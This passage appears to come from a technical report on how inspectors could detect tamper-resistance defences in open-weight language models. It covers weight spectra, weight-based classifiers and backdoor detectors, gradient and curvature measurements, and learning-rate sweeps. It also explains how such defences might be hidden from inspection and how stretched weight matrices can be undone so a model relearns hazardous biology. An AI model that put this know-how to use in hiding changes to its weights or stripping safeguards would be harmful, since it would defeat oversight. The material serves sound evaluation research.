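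The full list of singular values, or *spectrum*, contains more information. Researchers sometimes summarise its upper end with a *heavy-tail exponent*. If the frequency of squared singular values near λ is proportional to λ⁻ᵃ, the exponent is *a*. With *a* = 3, squared values near 20 are an eighth as common as those near 10. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues note in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) that Martin and Mahoney found that statistics derived from weight matrices correlate well with the performance of leading vision and language models. If the exponent mainly reflects how well a model was trained, a defended model that still works well may have a normal exponent, which would make the defence harder for an inspector to detect.

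Rosati and colleagues compared the spectra of publicly released defended models, including TAR and representation noising, with those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They wanted to know whether these defences slow training the way SpecDef does, by enlarging singular values and so raising curvature.

The singular values of the defended models' weight matrices did not look unusual. Each layer's mean singular value was close to the base model's, and no defended model had a singular value above about 15. The variance of the singular values was also small, typically about 0.45. The singular values were not systematically smaller than the base model's, so the defences had not shrunk the matrices.

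The team's explanation is that these defences come from ordinary training, with an optimiser such as Adam and a retain loss. This seems plausible, because if one direction of a matrix grew a thousandfold, the model would also get worse on harmless text unless something else cancelled the change. The models' behaviour also fits, since all of them learned hazardous biology at some learning rate, whereas a model with enormous curvature would have collapsed.

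The comparison rules out a crude trace but is weak evidence against a subtle one, because it covers a single base model and the plotted results are layer averages. In a matrix with 4,096 singular values, doubling the largest from 15 to 30 raises the mean by less than 0.004. The doubled value would exceed the team's limit of 15, but neither the mean nor the limit would reveal a change in the smallest singular values. If the smallest fell to 0.0001 while the largest stayed at 15, the condition number would be 150,000 and the variance would barely change. Rosati and colleagues infer from the small variance that the matrices are well conditioned, but a small variance doesn't establish that. This matters because the method of Zheng and colleagues can raise a condition number by shrinking the smallest singular value.

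The comparison also lacks a control group of harmlessly fine-tuned models. Suppose harmless fine-tuning changes a layer's mean singular value by 0.001 and TAR changes it by 0.01. Both models would look identical to the base model on a chart, but an inspector with enough control models could tell them apart. Nobody has shown that such a gap exists, but this analysis could not have detected one.

A more basic problem is that singular values don't show which directions a matrix stretches or shrinks. One matrix might triple the first number in its input and halve the second, while another halves the first and triples the second. Both have singular values of 3 and 0.5. If the inputs for hazardous text vary only in the first number, the second matrix passes on a sixth as much of that variation as the first matrix does.

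Rosati and colleagues suspect that existing defences use this kind of *spectral alignment*, in which activity on hazardous text lines up with directions that the weight matrices stretch very little. The loss would then become flat for that text while the spectrum stays normal. To test this, they applied a mild version of SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10, to 20 layers of each defended model. The model with representation noising had reached only 45.9% on hazardous biology after 510 steps, but with SpecDef applied it reached 63.0% in 26 steps. The undefended model also sped up, from 100 steps to 20, so part of the gain is unrelated to the defence. The defended model improved much more, though, which gives some support to the alignment explanation. If that is how these defences work, an inspector has to run text through the model to detect them, because the same weights could favour one topic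 and hinder another.

### Stretched matrices and inserted layers

Rosati and colleagues left SpecDef out of their chart because its singular values are orders of magnitude larger. A multiplier of 10,000 turns a singular value of 15 into 150,000. Even a multiplier of 1,000, which did not reliably stop training, would turn it into 15,000. Normal values vary between architectures, and the figure of 15 comes from one family of models, but an inspector would hardly need a carefully chosen threshold to notice a thousandfold increase.

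The layers that SpecDef inserts are just as unusual. Suppose it multiplies the top 25 singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a factor of 10,000. The compensating matrix then has 25 singular values of 0.0001 and 4,071 of exactly 1, which ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce. A developer who isn't using SpecDef might also put two linear layers side by side, by storing a large matrix as the product of two thin ones to save memory, but there would be no reason for those matrices to contain huge and tiny singular values that cancel.

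Extra layers also make the model bigger. Five compensating matrices of this size add about 84 million weights, or 1% of an eight-billion-weight model. An inspector could easily miss that increase in the file size, but the extra matrices would appear in a list of layers. When the team stretched every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model, the number of weights rose from 360 million to 876 million.

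Once an inspector has found a stretched matrix and its compensating partner, undoing the edit takes one multiplication. Call the original matrix *W*, the stretched one *S* and the compensating one *C*. For an input *x*, the edited model calculates *Sx* and then multiplies the result by *C*. Since nothing happens between the two steps,

*C*(*Sx*) = (*CS*)*x* = *Wx*

In the earlier example, where a singular value was stretched from 3 to 3,000, the product returns it to 3. The inspector can store this product in place of both matrices and fine-tune the model as usual. If the network applied a nonlinear function between *S* and *C*, such as setting negative numbers to zero, the inspector could not combine them into one matrix.

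The merged model gives the same outputs as the submitted one, apart from rounding. If it learns biology much faster, the difference must come from how the owner arranged the weights. Rosati and colleagues make this point more generally in their later paper on removing information. If a measurement stays the same whenever somebody rewrites the weights without changing the model's outputs, it can guarantee no more resistance than the fastest-learning version of the model has. An inspector who finds stretched matrices should therefore look for that version before drawing any conclusion from slow learning.

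A stretched matrix may have no obvious partner. The inspector can then split it into several matrices that share the stretch. For example, a singular value of one million becomes three factors of 100. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a Llama-3.1-8B model in which they had stretched one layer by a million. The model collapsed during fine-tuning with no added layers and with one, but with two it reached 60% on hazardous biology in 100 steps. The repair adds more parameters when the owner has stretched the whole network. For SmolLM2-360M with every layer stretched by 100,000, the repaired model had to be about four times as large as the stretched one.

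Another simple check, which involves no linear algebra, is to quantise the model. *Quantisation* stores weights with fewer digits, and developers routinely use it to save memory. When the team tried to undo SpecDef with quantisation, the model immediately lost its numerical stability. If a model works at full precision but fails after mild rounding, its singular values are worth examining more closely. A later section covers the owner's separate problem of hiding the inflated values.

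### Training a classifier on weights

A model with normal averages could still contain a pattern spread over thousands of weights. To look for one, researchers can train many networks in known ways and then train a classifier to recognise the training method from the weights. Measuring the distance between two networks' weights is a poor substitute, because neurons can swap places without affecting the output. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues point out in *Classifying the classifier* (2020) that two networks trained in the same way may be further apart than two trained differently.

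They trained 16,000 image classifiers with between 20,000 and 390,000 weights each. They chose each network's settings at random, including the dataset, optimiser, starting weights and activation function. About 3,000 of the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights. They used these to compare a neural network that took all the weights as input with a linear classifier that used 480 statistics, such as the mean, variance and percentiles of each type of weight in each layer.

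The neural network predicted nearly every setting the team tested with fairly high accuracy, except batch size, the number of examples per training step. The linear classifier was nearly as accurate at predicting the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. It did worse when the team calculated the statistics over the whole network instead of for each layer. So simple statistics can identify a training method if one calculates them separately for each layer and weighs the results together. Rosati and colleagues did not try this for defended models.

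The linear classifier identified the optimiser mostly from the convolutional layers' biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its output, and Llama's weight matrices have no biases. However, in a preliminary experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and the normalisation weights before running their neural classifiers, and accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary weight matrices evidently hold enough information on their own.

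It is less clear whether a classifier could do this for tamper-resistance training. Eilertsen and colleagues trained every network from scratch, whereas TAR only adjusts a model that has already been trained extensively. Most of the structure in that model's weights comes from the earlier training, and an undefended version shares it. Llama-3-8B also has about 20,000 times as many weights as the largest network in the study.

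Accuracy also depends on how many possibilities the classifier has to separate. *MLDS* (2021) describes classifiers that identify a network's training data from its weights, using 1,000 example networks for each dataset. The best classifiers reached up to 100% accuracy with five possible datasets, but only 46% with 100, which is far above the 1% expected from guessing but too low to rely on. An inspector only has to decide whether a model is defended or undefended, but the "undefended" group has to cover everything that honest developers do to their models.

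The inspector's model may also have an architecture that was absent from the classifier's training data. Unterthiner and colleagues tested this kind of transfer, although they predicted accuracy rather than training method. They trained 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights, on four image datasets and summarised each network with 56 statistics. A predictor using those statistics explained 98% to 99% of the variation in accuracy on held-out networks.

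They then used *Kendall's τ* to measure how well the predictor ranked networks from best to worst. τ is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2. For networks trained on the same image dataset as the networks used to train the predictor, τ was between 0.85 and 0.93, so the predictor ordered at least 92% of pairs correctly. For networks trained on a different dataset, τ fell to between 0.60 and 0.80, which means it ordered 80% to 90% of pairs correctly.

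The hardest test used 216 much larger networks with a different architecture, ResNet32. The predictor could use only final-layer statistics, because those have the same form in both architectures. Across three widths of ResNet32, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, so the predictor ordered 64% to 80% of pairs correctly. Some of the signal transferred, but an inspector judging a single model could not rely on it much.

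The predictor also responded to differences in the weights that don't affect accuracy. In networks with one common activation function, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the accuracy unchanged. When Unterthiner and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1, the predicted accuracy moved by more than 11 percentage points on average. *WeightCLIP* (2026) lists newer methods that account for symmetries such as the order of the neurons, which should remove some errors of this kind.

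*A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025), a newer collection of trained networks, includes measurements of each network's loss landscape and tests how well simple weight statistics predict them for ResNet-18 image classifiers. These measurements are a more relevant target for the inspector than accuracy because tamper resistance is a property of the loss landscape. However, the paper concludes that high fidelity will require more advanced predictors.

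For language models, the best results concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase sets off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that several detectors can recognise backdoored LoRA patches from their weights alone, with an AUC of 1.00, meaning that every poisoned patch scored higher than every clean one. The detectors use the directions of the change as well as its singular values, so they could in principle pick up an alignment that the singular values alone would miss. But a LoRA patch is the change itself, already separate from the base model. *Watch the Weights* (2025), which detects backdoors and unlearned topics, also starts from a known base model. An inspector without the base model would have to find a similar change within the full weights.

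One of the backdoor detectors needed 400 clean patches and 100 poisoned ones for each base model. A similar collection of TAR models would take a lot of compute. Each model requires 750 updates, with 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning per update, so 100 of them would take 4.8 million simulated steps on a model with billions of weights. Starting with the 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues tested would take less compute, but they share one parent model, and most unlearning methods were not designed to resist fine-tuning.

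A small collection could also make a classifier look better than it is. If one laboratory produced all the defended models and another produced the controls, the classifier might learn to recognise an optimiser, which Eilertsen and colleagues found easy to do. Near-copies split between the training and test data can also inflate accuracy, so Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network for each combination of settings. A fair test for tamper resistance would hold back an entire method and an entire base model, for example by training the classifier on TAR versions of Llama and testing it on gradient-sealed versions of Qwen. The ResNet32 results give little reason to expect high accuracy on such a test.

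## Are gradients and curvature abnormal at the submitted weights?

An inspector who has text on the target capability can measure how steep the loss is and how sharply it curves at the submitted weights before any fine-tuning.

Testing a model's answers is no substitute for measuring its gradients. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* gives an example of two models with identical outputs on forbidden and ordinary material but different gradients in the directions that affect the forbidden capability, so one step of fine-tuning teaches one of them more than the other. Nguyen and colleagues found a practical case. Before any attack, a Llama-2-7B model defended with BECON gave harmful answers to 0.67% of test prompts, compared with 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training. After fine-tuning on data that was one-fifth harmful, the rates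 were 3.72% for the BECON model and 23.94% for the other.

### Measuring steepness

The simplest measurement is the length, or norm, of the gradient on a chosen dataset. It takes one forward and one backward pass, which together need about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Running 100,000 tokens of text through a model with eight billion weights therefore takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or under a minute on a modern data-centre chip. The weights and the gradient each take 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per number.

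Small gradients are harder to measure than large ones, because the gradient varies from one example to the next and a batch average still contains some of that variation. Suppose the true gradient has length 0.1 and single examples typically deviate from it by 10. The average over 100 examples will have a length of about 1, ten times too large, so the inspector would miss a plateau. The inspector can avoid this by calculating the gradient on two separate batches and taking the dot product of the results, which on average equals the square of the true length.

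The norm also means little without the loss. For a bowl-shaped loss *L* with minimum *L*\*, Nguyen and colleagues show that

‖*g*‖² / (2σ_max) ≤ *L* − *L*\* ≤ ‖*g*‖² / (2σ_min)

where ‖*g*‖ is the gradient norm and σ_max and σ_min are the Hessian's largest and smallest singular values. They use this to explain why a small gradient doesn't show that a model has nearly learned the harmful task. If σ_min is tiny, the right-hand side is large, and the model can still be far from the minimum.

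An inspector can rearrange the inequality into a measure of steepness that allows for the loss:

steepness ratio = ‖*g*‖² / (2(*L* − *L*\*))

For a quadratic bowl, this ratio is a weighted average of the curvature in the directions that still separate the model from the minimum. With a loss gap of 7, a gradient of length 10 gives a ratio of about 7, and a gradient of length 0.1 gives about 0.0007. The inspector doesn't know the minimum loss *L*\*, but it can't be negative, so using *L* in place of the gap gives a ratio no higher than the true one. A language model's loss isn't a quadratic bowl, so the ratio is only useful for comparisons.

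### Measuring curvature

The Hessian of a large model is too big to write down, but an inspector can still multiply it by a vector. If *v* is a direction in weight space and ε a small number,

*Hv* ≈ (gradient at θ + ε*v* − gradient at θ) / ε

Nguyen and colleagues use the same shortcut in training to avoid building the Hessian. In the valley from the first section, with loss 50(*u* − 1)² + ½(*v* − 1)², the gradient is (−100, −1) at the origin and (−99, −0.99) after both weights increase by 0.01. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives (100, 1), which is the Hessian times (1, 1). The inspector should store the weights at 32 bits for this calculation, since 16-bit rounding can erase such small changes.

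*Power iteration* finds the largest curvature by starting with a random direction, then repeatedly multiplying it by the Hessian and scaling the result back to length 1. In the valley, ignoring scaling, (1, 1) becomes (100, 1) and then (10,000, 1), so two rounds give almost exactly the steep direction. Convergence is slower when the two largest curvatures are similar. If the second-largest is 90% of the largest, shrinking the error in the direction tenfold takes about 22 rounds.

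The *Lanczos method* uses the same products but combines them into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate both ends of the Hessian's spectrum, so it can find the most negative curvature as well as the most positive. Its most reliable form stores every direction it has used, and 30 of them would take 960 GB for this model. Neither method can give a useful condition number, because a large network has many directions of almost zero curvature in the middle of the spectrum, where Lanczos is least accurate.

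*Hutchinson's method* estimates the trace of the Hessian *H*, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. It draws a vector *z* whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, calculates *z* · *Hz*, and averages over several draws. For a two-by-two matrix with 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, each draw gives 6 or 2 with equal probability, and these average to the correct trace, 4. A trace near zero doesn't prove that the surface is flat, because positive and negative curvature can cancel.

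For an inspector who is about to fine-tune, the curvature along the gradient itself may be more useful than any of these. It takes only one product, and it predicts how much the best first step would lower the loss:

best learning rate ≈ (*g* · *g*) / (*g* · *Hg*)

predicted fall ≈ ½(*g* · *g*)² / (*g* · *Hg*)

At the origin of the valley, the loss is 50.5, and the first step is predicted to lower it by 50.01. That prediction is correct, but the step hardly changes *v*. If the dangerous skill depends on *v*, a large drop in loss on the first step is weak evidence about how long the skill takes to learn.

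| Measurement | Gradient calculations needed | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1, or 2 with separate batches | Steepness on one dataset |
| Curvature along the gradient | 2 | How far the best first step would lower the loss |
| Largest curvature, by power iteration | 1 per round, plus 1 | The limit on the learning rate |
| Both ends of the spectrum, by Lanczos | 1 per round, plus 1 | The largest positive and negative curvature |
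| Trace, by Hutchinson's method | 1 per random vector, plus 1 | Total curvature, with signs |

Thirty rounds of power iteration on 100,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes on one chip with enough memory. A thorough search over fine-tuning settings takes much more compute than that, so compute is not the main obstacle.

### A shortcut through small groups of examples

BECON's cheap substitute for the Hessian's condition number, which compares gradients from small groups of examples, starts from the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, a standard approximation to the Hessian:

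*H* ≈ *J S J*ᵀ

*J* describes how each weight affects the model's output scores, and *S* describes how the loss curves as those scores change. The approximation leaves out a term that grows with the model's prediction errors. Nguyen and colleagues follow earlier work in assuming that this term is often negligible. That assumption is less safe for an inspector, because prediction errors are large on the text where a defended model has a high loss.

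The Gauss-Newton matrix also equals an average over gradients, provided that one calculates them with labels sampled from the model's own predictions. The team therefore splits a batch of *B* examples into *K* groups of *M*, calculates each group's average gradient, and places these side by side as the columns of a matrix *G*. The estimate is

(*M*² / *B*) *G G*ᵀ

With their usual batch of 16 split into four groups of four, the factor in front is 1. BECON's bounds on the singular values of this estimate use only the lengths of the gradients in *G*.

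An inspector can improve on these bounds with little extra computation. *GG*ᵀ has billions of rows, but *G*ᵀ*G* has only *K* and has the same non-zero singular values. The smaller matrix also depends on the angles between the gradients, not just their lengths. For example, with a factor of 1 and two groups whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, the singular values are 16 and 9 if the gradients are perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the singular values are about 23.9 and 1.1, and the condition number rises from 1.8 to 21.

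Nguyen and colleagues use the true labels instead of sampled ones, which they acknowledge makes the estimate biased in general. In their tests this made little difference to the defence, changing harmful scores by at most 1.7 percentage points, but using true labels could mislead an inspector. With sampled labels, the expected gradient is zero, so the estimate reflects only curvature. With true labels, the slope adds an apparent curvature of *M* times its squared length. For groups of four (*M* = 4) and a slope of length 10, that adds 400, even if the surface has no curvature. An inspector who wants to separate steepness from curvature should sample the labels.

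### What the measurements have found

Rosati and colleagues recorded the loss and gradient norm while fine-tuning publicly released defended models. At the start, the defended models' gradients were often larger than the base model's. In the runs where the defence held, three of the models, defended with representation noising, NPO and GradDiff, then entered a region where the gradient was small and the loss stopped changing. GradDiff is an unlearning method that raises the loss on the unwanted material and penalises damage to the rest.

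In these runs, the models started on a slope at the submitted weights and reached a plateau only later. TAR probably follows the same pattern, since in its developers' run the loss fell for about 200 steps before levelling off. An inspector who measured the gradient only once, before fine-tuning, would have found it normal or even unusually large and might have expected the model to learn quickly.

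The large initial gradient is poor evidence of tamper-resistance training. When a model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is *p* − 1, which has size 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.999 when *p* is 0.001. Any model that predicts a text badly therefore starts with larger slopes, and a model trained on filtered data should too. The later plateau is more distinctive, but it wouldn't show that the owner intended resistance, because NPO and GradDiff are unlearning methods whose main purpose isn't to resist fine-tuning.

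In the language-model experiments, the team capped the gradient norm at 1 before each update, as is common in fine-tuning. An inspector who does the same has to record the norm before applying the cap. Otherwise, a gradient with norm 50 will be recorded as having norm 1.

BECON should behave differently, because its training penalises steepness at the submitted weights. The most direct evidence on its curvature comes from Qwen3-0.6B, where the Hessian's smallest singular value fell and its largest rose during BECON training, so the condition number increased. This suggests that the penalty on group gradients changes the curvature as well as shrinking gradients.

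However, Nguyen and colleagues measured this for only one low-rank patch in the model's last block, because even that took a lot of computation. They also merge such patches into the ordinary weights before release, so an inspector wouldn't have the two thin matrices that made up the patch and couldn't repeat the measurement exactly. The inspector could attach a new patch in the same place, but its curvature would depend on how they initialised it.

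Uneven curvature is also an unreliable sign of how strong the resistance is. Nguyen and colleagues trained some models with only the part of BECON that targets the condition number, then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems mixed with harmful data. On Qwen2-7B, this part alone reduced harmful answers from 14.54% to 3.62%, close to the full method's 2.48%. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced them only from 23.94% to 20.13%, while the full method reached 3.72%.

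An inspector can also examine the surface by moving the weights a short distance in random directions and testing the model's behaviour at each point. Nguyen and colleagues used a score called VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over such moves. BECON scored 31.81 and Booster, a related defence, scored 18.75. Both models were defended, so an inspector can't infer a normal score from the comparison. Random moves can also miss narrow features. In a space of eight billion dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular one is typically about 1/90,000, so random moves hardly test the direction an attacker would take.

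Rosati and colleagues studied stretched weight matrices by calculating the exact Hessian of two kinds of network with only 52 weights each. In one network, raising a matrix's largest singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the average top curvature of the output from about 8 to 580. At 5,000, it was about 3,500. They say exact analysis like this isn't possible for realistic architectures, so the claim that SpecDef raises curvature in large language models depends on their theory and on the collapse they saw during fine-tuning.

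### Is the flatness specific to one topic?

Rosati and colleagues suspected spectral alignment because the starting gradients were large but the singular values were normal. In spectral alignment, hazardous text lines up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch.

The linear model of Zheng and colleagues shows how this could flatten the loss for one topic. The curvature along the feature extractor's *i*-th principal direction is

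σᵢ² × Σⱼ γⱼ(*u*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ)²

Here σᵢ is the extractor's singular value and *u*ᵢ is the corresponding input direction. The *q*ⱼ are the principal directions of the data, and γⱼ is the strength of the data along each. These quantities give the curvature along each direction. The paper presents them as the Hessian's singular values, but that is true in general only if the two sets of directions coincide.

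Suppose the extractor has singular values of 3 and 0.5, and a dataset varies along only one direction, with a strength of 1. The top curvature then depends on that direction, even though the extractor stays the same. It is 3² = 9 if the data direction matches the extractor's first singular direction, 0.5² = 0.25 if it matches the second, and 0.51 if it is 80 degrees from the first.

In a deep network, the curvature also depends on how changes pass through the other layers. Rosati and colleagues argue that flat directions slow learning when the learning rate is too low to make progress along them, and that steeper directions can prevent an attacker from raising the rate. The second claim has limited support so far, because moderately higher rates overcame the existing defences they tested.

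Their main test of the hypothesis was indirect. Stretching 20 layers tenfold, as described earlier, allowed six of seven defended models to relearn hazardous biology within the training limit, which none of them had done without the stretch. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51%, and at least one of its runs collapsed.

But a higher learning rate had nearly the same effect. The unstretched models' scores in this test closely match those from the lowest rate in the team's main comparison, so the test probably used that rate. With the matrices stretched, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO (a variant of NPO) took about 196, 73 and 56 steps. In the main comparison, with no stretching but five times that learning rate, they took 223, 66 and 63. The results therefore fit alignment, but also any other explanation in which these models need larger updates.

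A second experiment suggests that the defences don't all have the same geometry. Rosati and colleagues again fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests at the lowest learning rate, but this time stretched five layers a thousandfold. The model with representation noising gave harmful answers to 70.5% of questions after about 40 steps, compared with 9.8% after 2,597 steps without stretching. Stretching made at least one TAR run collapse, and TAR's average was 39.6%. It also cut the undefended model's fine-tuning from 293 steps to about 33, with at least one collapse. Alignment could explain the result for representation noising, but there is less reason to apply that explanation to TAR.

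Comparing optimisers gives some further support. Sophia and AdaHessian, which estimate curvature during training and take larger steps where it is low, were very effective against existing defences, often more so than Adam. Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update, was not very effective. The team infers that the defended models have flat regions rather than badly conditioned weights. However, Muon was also slow at low learning rates on an unlearned model without SpecDef, so some of the difference may come from its settings.

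A more direct test would measure how much each weight matrix *W* stretches its input *x* when the model processes text. The inspector can calculate this as ‖*Wx*‖ / ‖*x*‖. If the singular values of *W* are 3 and 0.5, this ratio is always between 0.5 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, hazardous text should produce lower ratios than comparable harmless text in at least some layers. Curvature also depends on the error signals that travel backwards during training, so the inspector should calculate the same ratio for those, using the transpose of *W*.

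### Comparing the target topic with a harmless one

The alignment hypothesis suggests a broader comparison, between target data and matched harmless data on the same submitted model. This is a proposal and not an established test. An inspector could carry it out as follows:

1. Collect passages on the target capability and harmless passages of the same length and format, on which the model has a similar loss.
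2. Measure the steepness ratio, the curvature along the gradient and the stretch in each layer for both sets.
3. Move a copy of the model a short distance downhill on each set and repeat the measurements.
4. Divide each target value by the matching harmless value, and compare the results with the same ratios in control models.

The third step moves the weights because Rosati and colleagues saw slopes before the plateaus. BECON's training uses the same kind of move, with a total length of 0.1 across all the weights in the main experiments. Trying a few moves of different lengths would be safer than using one, because a plateau could begin further away.

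Matching the loss matters because predictions affect curvature even without a defence. The matrix *S* depends only on the probabilities the model gives each token. If two tokens are equally likely, its largest singular value is 0.5. If a thousand are equally likely, it is 0.001, so very uncertain predictions alone can reduce the top curvature 500-fold. Very confident predictions also reduce it, since probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a largest singular value of about 0.02. The inspector should therefore also match how widely the predictions spread. For a TAR model with a loss above 7, there may be no ordinary harmless text that matches, and the inspector would then have to rely more on control models.

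Suppose the loss is 4 on both hazardous biology and geology, and the gradient has length 0.2 on biology and 2 on geology. With the loss in place of the gap, the steepness ratios are 0.005 for biology and 0.5 for geology, so the biology ratio is a hundredth of the geology ratio. If control models give values between a half and two on the same comparison, the submitted model deserves further investigation. A data-filtered model should look more like the controls.

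Comparing two datasets on one model also partly cancels changes that apply to every topic. SpecDef should raise curvature on both geology and biology, so this comparison could miss it, but the stretched weights are easy to find by other means. Gradients still depend on how the owner arranged the weights as well as on what the model computes.

The harmless data should cover several topics at different distances from the target. If ordinary virology is the only control, a defence that also covers virology will flatten the loss surface on both sets, and the ratio will look normal. Tax law avoids that problem but differs from biology in vocabulary and style. A set that includes general biology, chemistry and law would show whether the surface flattens gradually or abruptly as topics get closer to the hazardous one.

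Another version needs less compute and no gradients. The inspector can take the activity in the model's last layer, which might have 4,096 values per token, and calculate how strongly those values vary together on each dataset. The resulting 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is small enough for the inspector to compute its condition number exactly. Zheng and colleagues define immunisation by condition numbers of this kind.

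That version tests only how easily a linear layer could learn from the final features. When Nguyen and colleagues adapted the framework of Zheng's team to Llama-2-7B, the model gave harmful answers to 27.75% of prompts after fine-tuning on mathematics mixed with harmful data, compared with 23.94% for the undefended model. The model trained to have awkward features on harmful text was therefore no harder to corrupt. Resistance could presumably exist in earlier layers without appearing in the final features.

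### When the inspector lacks the right data

If resistance depends on the topic, the comparison can miss it completely when the inspector uses text on the wrong topic. The inspector may not be allowed to hold the most dangerous material, and the owner may not reveal which data the defence used.

Some evidence suggests that the match need not be exact. In the gradient-sealing experiment, the team predicted which channels would change from only four facts about each invented author. The predictions correlated with the actual changes in all 24 layers, and blocking the predicted channels reduced learning more than blocking the same number of random channels. A small sample from the right domain can therefore point to the relevant parts of a model. An inspector who compared gradients channel by channel might find a local change that the overall norm hides.

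BECON also protected models against a different dataset of harmful examples. When one-tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, defended models gave harmful answers to 2.5% to 3% of prompts, compared with 11% to 16% for undefended models. If a defence affects learning from a second dataset, signs of it may well appear in gradients or curvature measured on that dataset too. However, both datasets cover harmful instructions in general, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that protection may weaken when the harmful behaviour differs substantially from the training examples.

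An owner could defend a model against learning a few specialist laboratory techniques but not the rest of virology. Gradients on the inspector's virology texts would then be normal, and the model would learn from those texts at a normal rate. These results would be accurate for those texts but would give no information about the techniques. A government laboratory that already holds the sensitive material could run the measurements and report only the numbers, so the inspector never needs to see the text.

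## Does a defended model respond unusually to fine-tuning?

Even with the right data, gradients and curvature at the submitted weights can miss a plateau that begins some distance away. A short training run follows the loss surface further out. Inspectors normally fine-tune a model to find out how good it can become, but they can also use these runs to measure the surface by changing one setting at a time and recording how the model's progress changes. A defended model might respond to these changes differently from ordinary models.

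### Changing the learning rate

The learning-rate comparison by Rosati and colleagues, which showed how an inspector could miss a capability, also shows how sensitive each model is to the rate. The team trained each model with AdamW on hazardous biology until it scored more than 60% on the exam or its perplexity doubled, and no run went past 510 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Score before training | At a rate of 0.000001 | At a rate of 0.000005 |
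|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | Passed 60% in 93 steps | 30 steps |
| ELM (unlearning) | 20.4% | 120 steps | 33 steps |
| RMU (unlearning) | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 40 steps |
| NPO (unlearning) | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 66 steps |
| Representation noising | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 40 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 126 steps |

To judge which of these responses is unusual, we need a baseline. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so if the rate is constant, the number of steps times the rate is a rough limit on how far a weight can travel. By this measure, the undefended model needed 93 millionths of movement at the lower rate and 150 millionths at the higher one, while the ELM model needed 120 and 165 millionths. Both models needed more movement at the higher rate, as we would expect if larger steps sometimes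 overshoot.

Representation noising has the opposite pattern. At the higher rate, 200 units of movement were enough, but at the lower rate the model was still at 46.8% after 510. RMU and NPO also needed less movement at the higher rate. This reversal could serve as a trace because an inspector can look for it with a few short runs and no parent model.

A plateau is one possible cause. Where the slope is slight, random variation between batches can determine the direction of each step, so the weights wander. Crossing a region 100 steps wide takes 100 steps in a straight line but roughly 10,000 at random. Making each step five times as long reduces those numbers to 20 and 400, so progress is much more sensitive to the learning rate when the weights wander. Rounding can have a similar effect, so the inspector should keep the weights at 32 bits during these runs too.

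TAR's figures don't establish a reversal, although it looks like the most extreme case in the table. It needed 630 units at the second-lowest rate, and 608 and 660 at the next two. The run at the lowest rate ended after 510 units. If TAR needs a little over 600 units, that run stopped about 100 steps too early. The model would then have had to gain almost 30 percentage points in the last fifth of the run, which seems unlikely, although a plateau followed by a sharp rise would produce that. Training for 1,000 steps at the lowest rate would settle the question.

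The 60% threshold also exaggerates some differences. RMU missed it by about four points at the lowest rate, but in the table this looks like a slowdown of more than twelvefold compared with the next rate. Only TAR stayed close to its starting score.

### A model that never learned the subject

The same comparison includes the data-filtered model of 6.9 billion weights from the first section, which O'Brien and colleagues trained for their study *Deep Ignorance*. It started at 40.8%. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, but at three times that rate, it reached 61.8% in about 126 steps.

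This is very similar to TAR's result. Both models made little progress in 510 steps at the lower learning rate and passed 60% in about 126 steps at the higher one. The filtered model also shows the reversal, since it passed 60% after 3,780 units of movement at the higher rate but not after 5,100 at the lower one. An inspector who treated sensitivity to the learning rate as proof of tamper-resistance training would have wrongly accused an owner who had only filtered the training data.

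The learning rates don't help tell the two apart. TAR's success came at 0.000005 and the filtered model's at 0.00003, but Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version of that model learns effectively only at 0.00001 or above. A rate that is slow for one architecture may be normal for another, so the inspector of an unfamiliar model should first find its useful range by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

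For a better comparison, the inspector could also repeat the learning-rate runs on a harmless subject, such as the grammar of a rare language, on which the model performs as poorly as it does on hazardous biology. If the two subjects are about equally hard for other models, a model that simply lacks the knowledge should learn both at about the same rate, while one with a defence specific to biology should learn the grammar faster. This is a proposal, and choosing two subjects of equal difficulty would take some work with control models.

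In their later paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that filtering slows learning by much. They fine-tuned the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart with plain stochastic gradient descent. The unfiltered model took a median of 125 updates to reach 60% on the training questions, and the filtered one took 150. They then changed how the weights were arranged in both models without changing the models' outputs. After this change, the filtered model took 125 updates and the unfiltered one took 225. Filtering the original model had added only 25 updates, while rearranging the unfiltered model's weights added 100.

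The rewriting relies on a symmetry in the attention layers, which compare vectors called queries and keys by their dot product. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 leaves each dot product unchanged. But gradient descent on the rewritten model is equivalent to training the original with a learning rate 64 times smaller for the query weights and 64 times larger for the key weights. The results of an ordinary learning-rate sweep, which uses one rate for the whole model, therefore depend partly on how the queries and keys are scaled.

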